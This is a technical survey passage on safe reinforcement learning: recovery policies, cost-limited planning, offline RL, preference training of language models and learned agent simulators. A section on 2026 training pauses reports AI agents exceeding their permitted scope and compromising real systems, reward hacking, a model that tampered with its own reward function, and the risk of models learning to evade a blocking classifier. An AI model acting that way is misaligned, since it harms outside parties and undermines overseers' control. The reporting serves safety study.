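A task policy proposes each action. If the critic estimates that the action's risk exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy, trained to reduce the risk, acts instead. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy would take control five steps before the certain collision. Both the critic and the recovery policy keep learning from new experience. In six simulated tasks, the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than with the best earlier method, and on a physical robot it was 3 times higher. Unlike a shield, the method doesn't require known dynamics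 and can work from camera images, but it offers no comparable guarantee when the critic is wrong.

Replacing actions also affects what the task policy learns. When the task policy proposes driving into a wall, the recovery policy turns the robot aside. If the agent stores the turn as the action, the task policy may keep proposing to drive into the wall, because the stored step doesn't include that proposal. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the result under the proposed action, so the task policy learns as if driving at a wall makes the robot turn aside.

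An agent trained with a filter that steers it away from walls can come to depend on the filter. If an intervention doesn't reduce its reward, the agent doesn't learn to avoid walls and may crash once the filter is removed. Engineers can keep the filter on after training or subtract some reward for each intervention.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, apply recovery policies to robots that continue learning after offline training. Their method, FARL, targets failures that need human help, such as a broken glass or a ball that rolls out of reach. It has three parts, all trained offline:

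1. A task policy learns from demonstrations of the task.
2. A recovery policy learns from demonstrations of escaping near-failures.
3. A world model learns from successes and failures to predict the constraint cost of the next few steps.

During online learning, the world model simulates what would follow each proposed action. If the predicted cost is too high, the recovery policy acts instead. Only the task policy continues to learn, because failure data are too scarce to update the recovery policy reliably.

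In simulation, FARL had 43.6 percent fewer episodes with failures than the same learning method without protection. Li and colleagues also replaced parts of FARL to see which ones mattered. The table gives the average number of episodes with failures in a million steps:

| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With planning instead of a recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
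| Kick a ball within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Looking ahead with a model helped most with the rolling ball. On the vase task, results varied so much between runs that the differences may be due to chance. Thousands of failures also remained, and with a real robot, those in the wall task would have damaged 3,393 objects.

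The researchers then trained a Franka robot arm on three tasks for 50 episodes each. Collecting the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes of human effort per task. FARL reduced the number of failing steps by 73.1 percent on average.

The paper also reports an 11.3 percent improvement in performance, which matches FARL's average gain over its own starting policies. The unprotected method gained about 15 percent, but from lower starting points. The experiment therefore supports the claim that FARL prevents failures without much loss of performance, but not the claim that preventing failures makes the robot learn better.

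FARL's theory does predict such a benefit, assuming that safe actions bring a higher return on average than risky ones. This assumption is plausible when a failure ruins the task, but it can be false if the quickest route passes close to a vase and the reward does not penalize breaking it.

A safety critic can miss kinds of failure that nobody demonstrated, such as a cable catching on the table. FARL's world model and recovery policy stay fixed, so they cannot learn from such a failure. The task policy also changes during training and may reach states that are missing from their training data. Fast events are hard to catch because the robot observes and acts only about five times a second, and a ball rolling at 1 meter a second travels about 20 centimeters between checks.

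### Foreseeing costs with a learned model

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds cost predictions to DreamerV3's world model. Like PETS, it plans each action by simulating many action sequences and refining the best. If enough sequences stay below the cost limit, it refines the ones with the highest reward out of those. Otherwise, it refines the ones with the lowest cost.

The planner simulates only a short plan, so it scales the plan's cost up to a whole episode. Suppose a plan of 15 steps touches a hazard once, at a cost of 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Ignoring discounting, the estimated cost is 1/15 × 1,000 ≈ 67, so a limit of 25 would exclude this plan. One version of SafeDreamer also uses a multiplier and a cost critic to account for harm after the plan ends. Another version trains a policy on imagined steps, as DreamerV3 does.

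Huang and colleagues report that SafeDreamer achieves nearly zero cost on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including some where the agent receives only images. But its model first has to learn what a hazard looks like. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) points out that an accurate model requires experience of potentially unsafe states, while avoiding all of them requires knowing the hazards in advance. A low final cost therefore doesn't guarantee that training was safe. When no imagined plan meets the cost limit, SafeDreamer still acts on the lowest-cost plans it found, which may be dangerous.

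Planning within a cost limit also assumes the model's estimates are correct, so a plan can look safe because of model exploitation. To address this, Latyshev and colleagues compare each plan with the action of a separately trained safe policy. Their agent follows the plan only if its critics predict at least as much reward and no more cost than for the safe policy's action. The agent can still follow an unsafe plan if the critics underestimate its cost.

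Sampling-Based Safe RL, which Vignola and colleagues presented in May 2026, draws many versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and runs a policy only if its expected cost stays below the limit by a margin in every version. If at least one version is close to the real system, the policy should be safe on the real system too. Each policy must also visit states where the model's predictions are sufficiently uncertain, and exploration ends when no safe policy can do so.

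Under its assumptions, the method keeps the expected cost of every episode within the limit with high probability. The engineer must know how far the real dynamics can differ from the initial model and have at least one policy that is safe for all dynamics within that range. The required margin is

ζ · √n · T² · C_max / σ

where ζ is the error of the closest version in each state variable, n the number of state variables, T the number of steps in an episode, C_max the highest cost per step and σ the size of the random noise. With four variables, 100 steps, costs of at most 1 and σ = 0.1, an error of just 0.001 requires a margin of 200. That is twice the highest cost an episode can have, so no policy would qualify. A much smaller error would give a usable margin, but it would also require far more versions.

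The experiments used only 30 versions, and the main experiments drew them in a way the theory does not cover. Still, the method stayed within the limit throughout training on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A variant that checked only the average prediction exceeded the limit on both tasks.

Vignola and colleagues also tested the approach on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tires. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact with the tires. They first collected 25,000 real steps with a safe but mediocre policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes. They replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks, which removed the formal guarantee. In three training runs, the average cost stayed within the limit while the reward improved. When they checked only the average prediction,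 costs were higher.

If no policy is safe in every version, the theoretical algorithm cannot run any policy. The pendulum and cart-pole experiments used penalties instead of strict limits, so their planner would still choose one. Stopping would be safer if the machine can stand still, but not if it is already moving. The guarantee also covers only expected cost, so it does not rule out an occasional serious accident.

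### Safe learning from logged data

An agent that learns only from a log does no harm by exploring, but it may do harm once deployed. It must estimate costs as well as rewards, and the extrapolation error that makes reward estimates too high can also make cost estimates too low. The policy then favors the actions whose costs the critic underestimates most. Raising the multiplier on the cost does not correct this, because it gives more weight to the same low estimates.

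The log may show too few accidents even for actions it contains. If an action causes an accident 10 percent of the time, there is a 12 percent chance that 20 trials will include none. A cautious method raises uncertain estimates of accident risk, just as pessimism lowers uncertain estimates of reward. With a strict limit on risk, this may leave no acceptable policy. The owner then has to gather more data or keep the existing controller.

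Durkin and colleagues tested safe deployment for the chemical industry on a simulated reactor that makes polymers in a reaction that releases heat. The logs came from conventional controllers with randomly varied settings, and the tasks were starting the reactor and switching between two grades of product in either direction. With both behavioral cloning and implicit Q-learning (IQL), the reactor could settle slightly off the target operating point.

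To correct this, Durkin and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the cost of each action in a given state. The network makes the cost a convex function of the action, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. At deployment, the controller adjusts each proposed action slightly to lower its estimated cost, which requires no retraining of the policy. They report that offline learning, particularly with the correction, could outperform conventional control and stayed stable in all three tasks.

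The correction resembles a Lyapunov function but was not trained to be one, so it does not guarantee stability. Its single minimum makes the lowest estimated cost easy to find, even if that estimate is wrong. The network learns from the same kind of records as the policy, so both can err when an unusual disturbance occurs. A filter based on separate knowledge, such as the reactor's cooling capacity, would not share this weakness.

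## Language models: logged preferences, fresh samples and safety limits

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Each token is added to the end of the text, so there is no transition rule to learn. Researchers often treat a whole response as a single action.

The three shortages also apply to language models. A model can easily write thousands of responses, but people need time to judge them, so fresh human judgments are scarce. Developers often have only a fixed log of past judgments. When a model works as an agent on websites and computers, each step takes time and a wrong step can harm someone.

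### Learning from a log of preferences

For each prompt x, a preference log holds two responses, y₁ and y₂, and a record of which one a person preferred. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that every response has a hidden reward r and a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the rewards differ by 1.1, people choose the higher-reward response 75 percent of the time.

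Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the log in two steps. It first fits a reward model, a network that predicts r. The language model then writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and training maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the starting one, and β sets how strongly training holds the two together.

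Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs neither the reward model nor the fresh responses. The best policy for the objective above is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for r gives the reward difference between two responses in terms of the language model's own probabilities. DPO puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimizes

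−log σ( β · log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β · log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other one. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 75 percent of the time, the starting model writes both equally often, and β is 0.5. The trained model should then write A nine times as often as B.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) classifies DPO as offline reinforcement learning because it trains on fixed data without exploring. DPO treats each response as a single decision, so its updates don't rely on estimates of later values, and it avoids the worst fault of offline Q-learning. Distribution shift is still a problem because the loss is computed only on logged responses.

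### What the log leaves open

Suppose a third response, C, never appears in the log, and the starting model never writes it. A model that writes A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent has the same DPO loss as one that writes A 45 percent of the time, B 5 percent and C 50 percent. Both write A nine times as often as B, and the loss depends only on that ratio. RLHF would rule out the second model, because it computes the divergence from the starting model on the model's own fresh responses, and C makes that divergence infinite.

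*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) turns this example into a theorem about coverage. DPO can fail completely unless the starting model covers every possible policy, even if DPO's implied rewards are accurate on average for the starting model's responses. RLHF needs coverage only of policies whose divergence from the starting model is at most 2R/β, where R is the largest score the reward model can give. Real networks give every response some tiny probability, so the infinite divergence is an idealization. RLHF's condition can also be demanding, because a policy within that divergence may still produce some responses exponentially more often than the starting model does.

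Song and colleagues then built a hybrid, HyPO, which trains on logged pairs with the DPO loss and computes the divergence on fresh responses. Nobody has to label the fresh responses. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, they obtained these results:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Divergence from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
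| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO still won less often than PPO, which also uses a reward model to score its fresh responses.

### Fixed and fresh responses compared

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested the coverage explanation directly. They used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, and changed only where the responses came from. A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabeled four public datasets in place of human judges. The offline version trained on those pairs. The online version used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then judged fresh responses from the policy. Both versions had the same information about preferences, so an advantage for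 fresh responses was far from certain.

Online training nevertheless generally had a higher win rate at the same divergence from the starting model. Its best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on two of them.

Tang and colleagues tested whether coverage was the reason by saving every pair from an online run, shuffling the pairs and training offline on them. This data had exactly the same coverage as the online run, but it barely improved offline training, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, where offline training came close to online. Light shuffling didn't hurt performance, so the responses apparently need to be only roughly up to date.

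Offline training on better responses, written by the finished online policy, produced a model only slightly better than the starting one. Training on responses similar to the starting model's own did help. Offline-trained models were better than online-trained ones at picking the preferred response from a logged pair (60 to 70 percent accuracy against less than 50 percent), but they wrote worse responses.

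Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, repeated the comparison on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied how often they replaced the model writing the responses with a fresh copy. They also tested GRPO, an online method that samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. A program checked the answers to math problems, and a reward model scored the responses to chat prompts.

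| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new copy every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, new copy every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new copy every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement on each test, even though its log came from the starting model. On math, using a new copy of the model every 100 updates was enough to match online DPO, but on chat prompts that interval made training unstable. Occasional refreshing is convenient for agents with long tasks because training can continue while slow attempts finish. The experiments cover only one starting model.

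Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that coverage can improve during training. With large enough batches, each round of online DPO brings the model closer to the target, so its next responses are more informative. Let C be the coverage coefficient, ε the permitted error and R a bound on how far the target lies from the starting model. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the batch size, an offline learner needs at least C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while online DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε). For C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is a million comparisons offline and about 39,000 online.

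The proof assumes a simple class of policies and correct preference labels for each new batch. It also doesn't explain Tang and colleagues' result with the shuffled log, because shuffling removes no comparisons. Coverage therefore explains only the part of the gap that comes from responses a log leaves unconstrained and from the value of new labels near the target. The rest seems to come from the training process, which works better when the model keeps training on comparisons between responses it would write now.

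Fresh responses do not always give better results. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO rose about 0.6 above its baseline and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied more. *CroCo* attributes the difference to biases in the reward model, which online training kept amplifying. This is plausible, but the comparison alone does not prove it.

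### Over-optimizing the reward model

A reward model learns to predict human judgments, and it is most reliable on responses similar to those that people compared. Training a language model to maximize the reward model's scores can lead to responses with scores that are too high. This is called over-optimization, and it is the counterpart of model exploitation in a learned environment.

Tang and colleagues measured overoptimization with the 11-billion-parameter model as the true judge, following a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in 2023. As training moved the policy away from the starting model, the policy's win rate rose and then fell. The smaller preference model also became less accurate on the policy's responses as they drifted from its training data. Offline training produced the same rise and fall without a separate reward model, because the DPO and IPO losses turn the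 policy itself into a reward model.

Reward models often favor long answers. Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses to chat prompts grow longer for this reason, so they chose the final version of each model by a length-adjusted score. The model they trained only on chat rewards also fell from 47.4 to 35.0 on Math500. Some of that drop may be ordinary forgetting, but the model clearly did not improve in general as its chat reward rose.

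*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the measurement with a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It finds that performance grows roughly in proportion to

√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted divergence from the starting model. With 10,000 comparisons, log M is 9.2. If the hidden constants were 1, raising K from 4 to 9 would improve performance by half, and raising it beyond 9.2 would add nothing. Moving that ceiling is expensive, because even 100 million comparisons would raise it by only 41 percent.

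The formula fitted the measurements closely across model sizes, noise levels and optimization methods, with R² between 97 and 99 percent. It describes a plateau, whereas Tang and colleagues' curves turn down, so it is more useful for predicting when further optimization stops helping than how much harm it can do. In both studies the "true" judge was another model, and people may have preferences that neither model captures.

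### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

A single reward model combines helpfulness and harm into one score, and the developer cannot easily see how it trades one against the other. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. It then trains the language model under a constraint, maximizing the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

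*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training the cost model on pairs of responses, with labels for which response is safer and whether each one is safe. The comparisons train the model to rank responses by harm. The safety labels push the cost above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones, so zero is a natural limit.

A Lagrange multiplier λ then balances the two scores, as in the robot experiments. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives the update as

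ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · J_C

where α is a learning rate and J_C is a moving average of how far the cost exceeds its limit. The method also divides the training signal by 1 + λ. At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight, and at λ = 4 the cost has 80 percent of it. The logarithm keeps λ positive but makes a small multiplier slow to react. With α = 0.1 and an excess of 2, one update raises λ by 22 percent if it starts at 1, and by only 2 percent if it starts at 0.1.

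*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Safe RLHF shifted the whole distribution of costs downwards for Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A cost model measured this shift, so the result doesn't account for harm that the cost model fails to detect.

As with the robots, a limit on the average allows rare but very harmful answers, because very safe answers to harmless questions can offset them.

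Later methods change the constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD compares whole cost distributions instead of averages. The paper's own method trades off reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

### Simulated websites and tools

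An agent that books flights or repairs software takes many steps per attempt, and live websites are slow, expensive and hard to reset, so developers have started to train agents inside learned simulators. The simulator is a language model that predicts what the website or program would return after each of the agent's actions.

DreamGym, from *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), closely resembles Dyna. Its simulator reasons step by step about an action's result before producing the next state and a reward. A replay buffer that starts with real records keeps these predictions realistic, and the system generates new tasks that are difficult for the current agent. On WebArena, a set of test websites poorly suited to ordinary reinforcement learning, DreamGym beat every baseline by more than 30 percent. In settings where real training is possible but costly, it matched GRPO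 and PPO while the agent practiced only on synthetic steps, so training needed no real interaction beyond the records the simulator started with.

*C-World* (2026) applies the idea to software tools, simulating them so that an agent can practice without live access. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) includes a simulator that has to predict the exact output of a computer terminal.

These simulators make the same kinds of errors as other learned models. If each simulated reply is right 98 percent of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step task has a 67 percent chance of running without a simulator error, and a 50-step task has a 36 percent chance. Wrong replies can also reward bad habits. If a simulated shop accepts orders without a delivery address, for example, an agent trained there could learn to leave the address out. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (2025) warns of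 skills that depend on such errors and recommends regular checks in the real environment.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) concentrates those checks where exploitation is most likely. Its agent proposes machine-learning experiments, and a language model predicts their results from records of earlier ones. The system then runs a few of the proposals with the highest predictions and adds the real results to the records. An overrated proposal is likely to be among those few, so a real run soon reveals the error. A related method, WMRL, uses real runs to rescale all the predictions with a monotone mapping. This mapping preserves the order of the predictions, so it can correct their scale but not their ranking.

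The agent can also learn from prediction without practicing in a simulator. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) first trains the agent to predict the results of its actions, rewarding predictions that are close in meaning to what happened, and then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. This combination beat reinforcement learning alone on household tasks in a text world and on customer-service tasks. MR.Q benefits from prediction in a similar way.

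### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation acted outside their permitted scope and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also reached four other services. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations.

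Both companies then held back reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, including some for its Astra model, while it improved isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls but held some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. The large run restarted on August 28, and some small experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. In a separate statement, OpenAI said meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

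Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models in higher-risk environments for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by August 31. Some environments still needed human review, and others needed a better monitor.

The safety budget, rather than data or computing power, limited these runs. Better containment and more evidence about the models' behavior allowed them to continue. Some of the harm also fell on outsiders who had not agreed to any budget, so a company could not simply decide to accept more harm.

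Part of the shortage at Anthropic was in vetting capacity. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and many allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. In February it had discarded three days of one model's training after finding signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults, including broken tasks and wrong settings.

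Anthropic then tested whether such faults could lead to behavior like that in the incidents. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed reward hacking, then observed it in simulations where another language model simulated every tool, so no real systems were at risk. The model attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several released models, misbehaved less. The experiment supports the view that exploiting a flawed reward can lead to wider misbehavior. It cannot show how much flawed rewards contributed to the actual incidents, and Anthropic does not consider them the only cause.

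Anthropic's new safeguards include a form of safety filter for evaluations, a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Training needed a modified version, because a model that loses reward whenever the classifier blocks an action may learn to evade the classifier. Subtracting reward for each intervention is therefore riskier with a language model than with a robot, where it can teach the robot to stay away from walls.

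These safeguards depend on detecting problems, which has had mixed results. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed signs of misalignment this severe, and said it had added tests for the behaviors involved.

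In OpenAI's simulated tasks that tempted a model to target surrounding systems, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. On September 9, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

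## Choosing a method for a given problem

An engineer can usually find out which resource is scarce before training anything, mostly by doing simple arithmetic, checking existing records and asking the people who run the system now.

### Count the available steps

The engineer first compares how many steps the system can supply with how many an ordinary model-free learner would need. A cooling plant that makes a decision every five minutes produces 105,120 steps a year, so a learner that needs a million steps would take about 9.5 years. A robot that acts 20 times a second produces a million steps in about 14 hours.

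The number of steps a learner needs is harder to estimate. The best guide is a trial run on a simplified simulation of the task, and published results give a rough range. Smith and colleagues' robot learned to walk in 20,000 steps, while SAC used 3 million on the simulated Ant. At one step every five minutes, these would take about 10 weeks and 29 years.

The number of steps can also be misleading, since a year of steps at the cooling plant includes only one summer. The owner may not wait a year, either. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that building managers expected a learned controller to match the old one within a few weeks. At one decision every five minutes, three weeks provides about 6,000 steps.

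### Test the simulator on changed actions

A simulator makes up for a shortage of interaction only if it correctly predicts what happens when the controller acts differently. Low prediction error on past records does not prove this, because the recorded actions may hardly vary. Luo and colleagues trained a model on the old controller's log and found that its predictions often did not depend on the actions at all. The predictions were still accurate because most of the recorded actions never changed.

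The researchers therefore tested how the model responded to single changes. In one kind of test, they took a recorded moment with two chillers running, changed the number to one and left everything else the same. They then compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected from the records and from expert knowledge. The records showed that two chillers used more energy than one at a cooling load of about 200 tons (700 kilowatts), but less at 800 tons.

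They came to decide whether to deploy a new model mainly by its average result over many such tests, and they accepted some increase in ordinary prediction error to improve that result. This is a practical response to objective mismatch. The same tests work on a simulator that engineers wrote by hand. Where a few real trials are possible, running two or three different controllers in both the simulator and the real system also shows whether the simulator ranks them correctly.

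### Check what the log covers

The next step is to think of policies that might be better than the current one and check whether the log contains their actions and the states those actions lead to. Industrial logs often lack them. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that most industrial controllers always respond to a given state in the same way, which makes importance sampling uninformative about a policy that responds differently. Old records can also describe equipment that has since worn out.

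Records from several past policies can be more useful than random variation alone, because random actions may rarely reach the states that a new policy would visit. Rawat simulated a shop that offers discounts to 40 customers in a row, where frequent discounts lead later customers to expect them. Of the six policies compared, never offering a discount was best. One log of 500 episodes with completely random discounts included every action, but the no-discount policy spent 75 percent of its time in states where customers expected smaller discounts than in 99 percent of that log. Fitted Q-evaluation could not rank the policies from it, with an average rank correlation of −0.04. With an equally large log from seven different pricing rules, the correlation was 0.70.

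The effective sample size gives a quick measure of overlap between a log and a new policy:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the importance weight of each episode. If one episode has a weight of 100, another has 50 and the rest have almost none, the result is 22,500 / 12,500 = 1.8, however long the log is. For the no-discount policy and the random log, Rawat's result was 1.5 out of 500.

No formula can show whether past decisions depended on unrecorded facts, as they may have in the sepsis data. The engineer has to ask the operators what they look at, listen for or know before they act, then check whether the log includes it. If something important is missing, the owner can start recording it or choose at random in a small share of decisions where either option is safe.

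### List the failures that cannot be undone

For each irreversible failure, the owner should write down a tolerable rate and a safe fallback, such as returning to the old controller or stopping. The engineer can then calculate whether testing could ever show that the system meets that rate.

If a policy fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, this chance must be no more than 5 percent at p = 0.0001. That requires

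n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000 episodes

without a single failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 47,000. Even a policy that is ten times safer than required, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, has only a 74 percent chance of getting through 30,000 episodes without a failure.

At one episode a day, the test would take 82 years. Ten robots repeating a three-minute task around the clock could finish it in about six days, but they would have to start again whenever the policy changed. The calculation is also valid only if episodes are independent and test conditions match those in deployment. Protection against most serious failures therefore has to come from a safety filter or a fallback that does not rely on the learned policy.

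Writing the limits down can take a long time. Luo and colleagues worked with the building managers and Trane, which supplied the control system, to define 59 limits on actions and 24 on later measurements. The managers had never needed to state them so precisely. Some limits conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action, while others forbade actions that the old controller took. Checking a draft list against the old controller's log would reveal many such mistakes before training.

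According to Bloor and colleagues, process plants typically need limits that hold at every step, during and after training, so limiting expected cost is not enough.

### Rule out simpler methods

Reinforcement learning is worth using only if the current action affects what the controller will face later. Facebook's Horizon platform, which Rawat describes, checks this with a model fitted to logged data. If nothing in the recorded state helps to predict the next state, supervised prediction is enough. If no part of the state both responds to the action and helps to predict the reward, the problem is a bandit problem, and the controller can estimate each action's reward and choose the best action. Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications because much of their value came long after the decision.

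If the log comes from a near-expert and matching that expert is good enough, imitation is simpler. If engineers already have a good model of the dynamics, they can plan with it directly. Bloor and colleagues describe model predictive control as the most established advanced method in the process industries, partly because it handles constraints explicitly. Simpler PID controllers still hold most temperatures and flows at their targets.

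For well-understood plants, Bloor and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning mainly for choosing those targets, called setpoints. Even there, it is useful only when the process and the economic conditions change at similar speeds. If a plant settles within minutes and prices change once a day, each day's setpoint is a separate optimization problem. Bayesian optimization can solve it by using a statistical model of earlier trials to choose each new one.

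Bloor and colleagues also report a persistent gap between simulated studies and industrial use, although there are exceptions. One team controlled the acidity of an open-air algae reactor with a policy that learned from a PID controller's records and then updated daily on the real system. Another used Cal-QL to pretrain a distillation column controller on plant records, then fine-tuned it online.

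Particle accelerators are a similar case. Anzalone (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* that Bayesian optimization finds one good setting, while reinforcement learning produces a policy that can respond to every state. A policy is more useful if the same tuning task recurs and a fast simulator is available, because it can be trained once and reused. It is also useful when decisions are needed faster than an optimizer can run, or when the equipment is faulty. Bayesian optimization remains preferable in the opposite conditions, such as a one-off adjustment without a simulator.

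### Match the answers to a method

If reinforcement learning still seems worthwhile, the answers point to a starting method:

| Shortage | Method | Assumption to check | First warning sign | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, thanks to a good simulator | Model-free training in the simulator | The simulator responds correctly to changed actions | Real returns are well below simulated ones | Existing controller |
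| Interaction | Model-based learning, or model-free learning with many updates per step | The model predicts rewards as well as states | The policy scores far better in the model than in reality | Training without imagined data |
| No new data, only a log | Conservative offline learning | The log covers a better policy and the reasons for past decisions | Estimated values exceed the best recorded returns | Cloning or the existing policy |
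| Safety budget | A safety filter for single failures, a cost limit for average harm | The filter's model and sensors are accurate, and the cost includes the real harm | Near misses increase | Known safe policy |
| A log now, limited interaction later | Offline learning, then fine-tuning | The offline policy is good enough to run | Returns fall early in fine-tuning | Offline policy without updates |
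| Interaction and safety budget | Model-based learning with a cost limit, starting from a safe policy | The range of models includes the real system | Real costs exceed predicted costs | Starting policy |
| Only a log, and a small safety budget | Offline learning that is cautious about reward and cost, plus a separate filter | The log contains failures, or other knowledge makes up for them | The policy reaches states missing from the log | Existing controller |
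| All three | Learned setpoints above an existing controller | That controller is safe at every permitted setpoint | It has to take over more often | Existing controller alone |

Engineers can also ease a shortage by giving the agent less to decide. Rawat describes a hotel chain whose agent only chose the average discount from three values, while an ordinary optimizer divided the rooms between types of booking. In a trial at five hotels, revenue per available room rose by 11.8 percent compared with a weighted mix of similar hotels. Alibaba's inventory system learns a target stock level and orders the difference between that target and the stock on hand or on its way. With this rule, one learning algorithm needed 11 combinations of settings to beat a rival method, instead of 17.

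Most of the confirmed deployments in Rawat's survey are similarly narrow. None of them uses conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning or a model-based offline method as an unconstrained controller on its own. But the survey leaves out robotics and games, so it provides little evidence about what works there.

### Cooling commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues tested their controller on the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed commercial building. They had no accurate simulator and less than a year of records from a rule-based controller. Their main constraint was the number of interaction steps with varied actions. The old records contained about ten times as much data as their own agent had collected, but they trained on the agent's data alone because, with the old records included, the model could not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use.

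The system retrained an ensemble of networks every day to predict the energy use and the 24 measurements subject to limits that would result from each possible setting. Every five minutes, the agent considered up to 100,000 permitted settings and discarded those whose predicted measurements, plus a margin for disagreement between the networks, would break a limit. It usually chose the remaining setting with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for uncertainty, and occasionally explored. If no safe setting remained, the old controller took over.

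For three months at each site, the agent and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, and kept within the limits about as often as the old controller. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when plants use the most energy. The tests took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, so the savings over a full year could be lower.

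The checks above support the narrow set of actions and the fallback. They would also have revealed the lack of variation in the log, so the owners could have safely varied some settings before training. It is less clear that the problem needed reinforcement learning. A hand-written rule chose how many chillers to run, a decision whose effects last for hours, and the learned part looked only 15 minutes (three steps) ahead. A bandit method might have done nearly as well. The tests also did not include model predictive control, which would have required a detailed physical model of each building.

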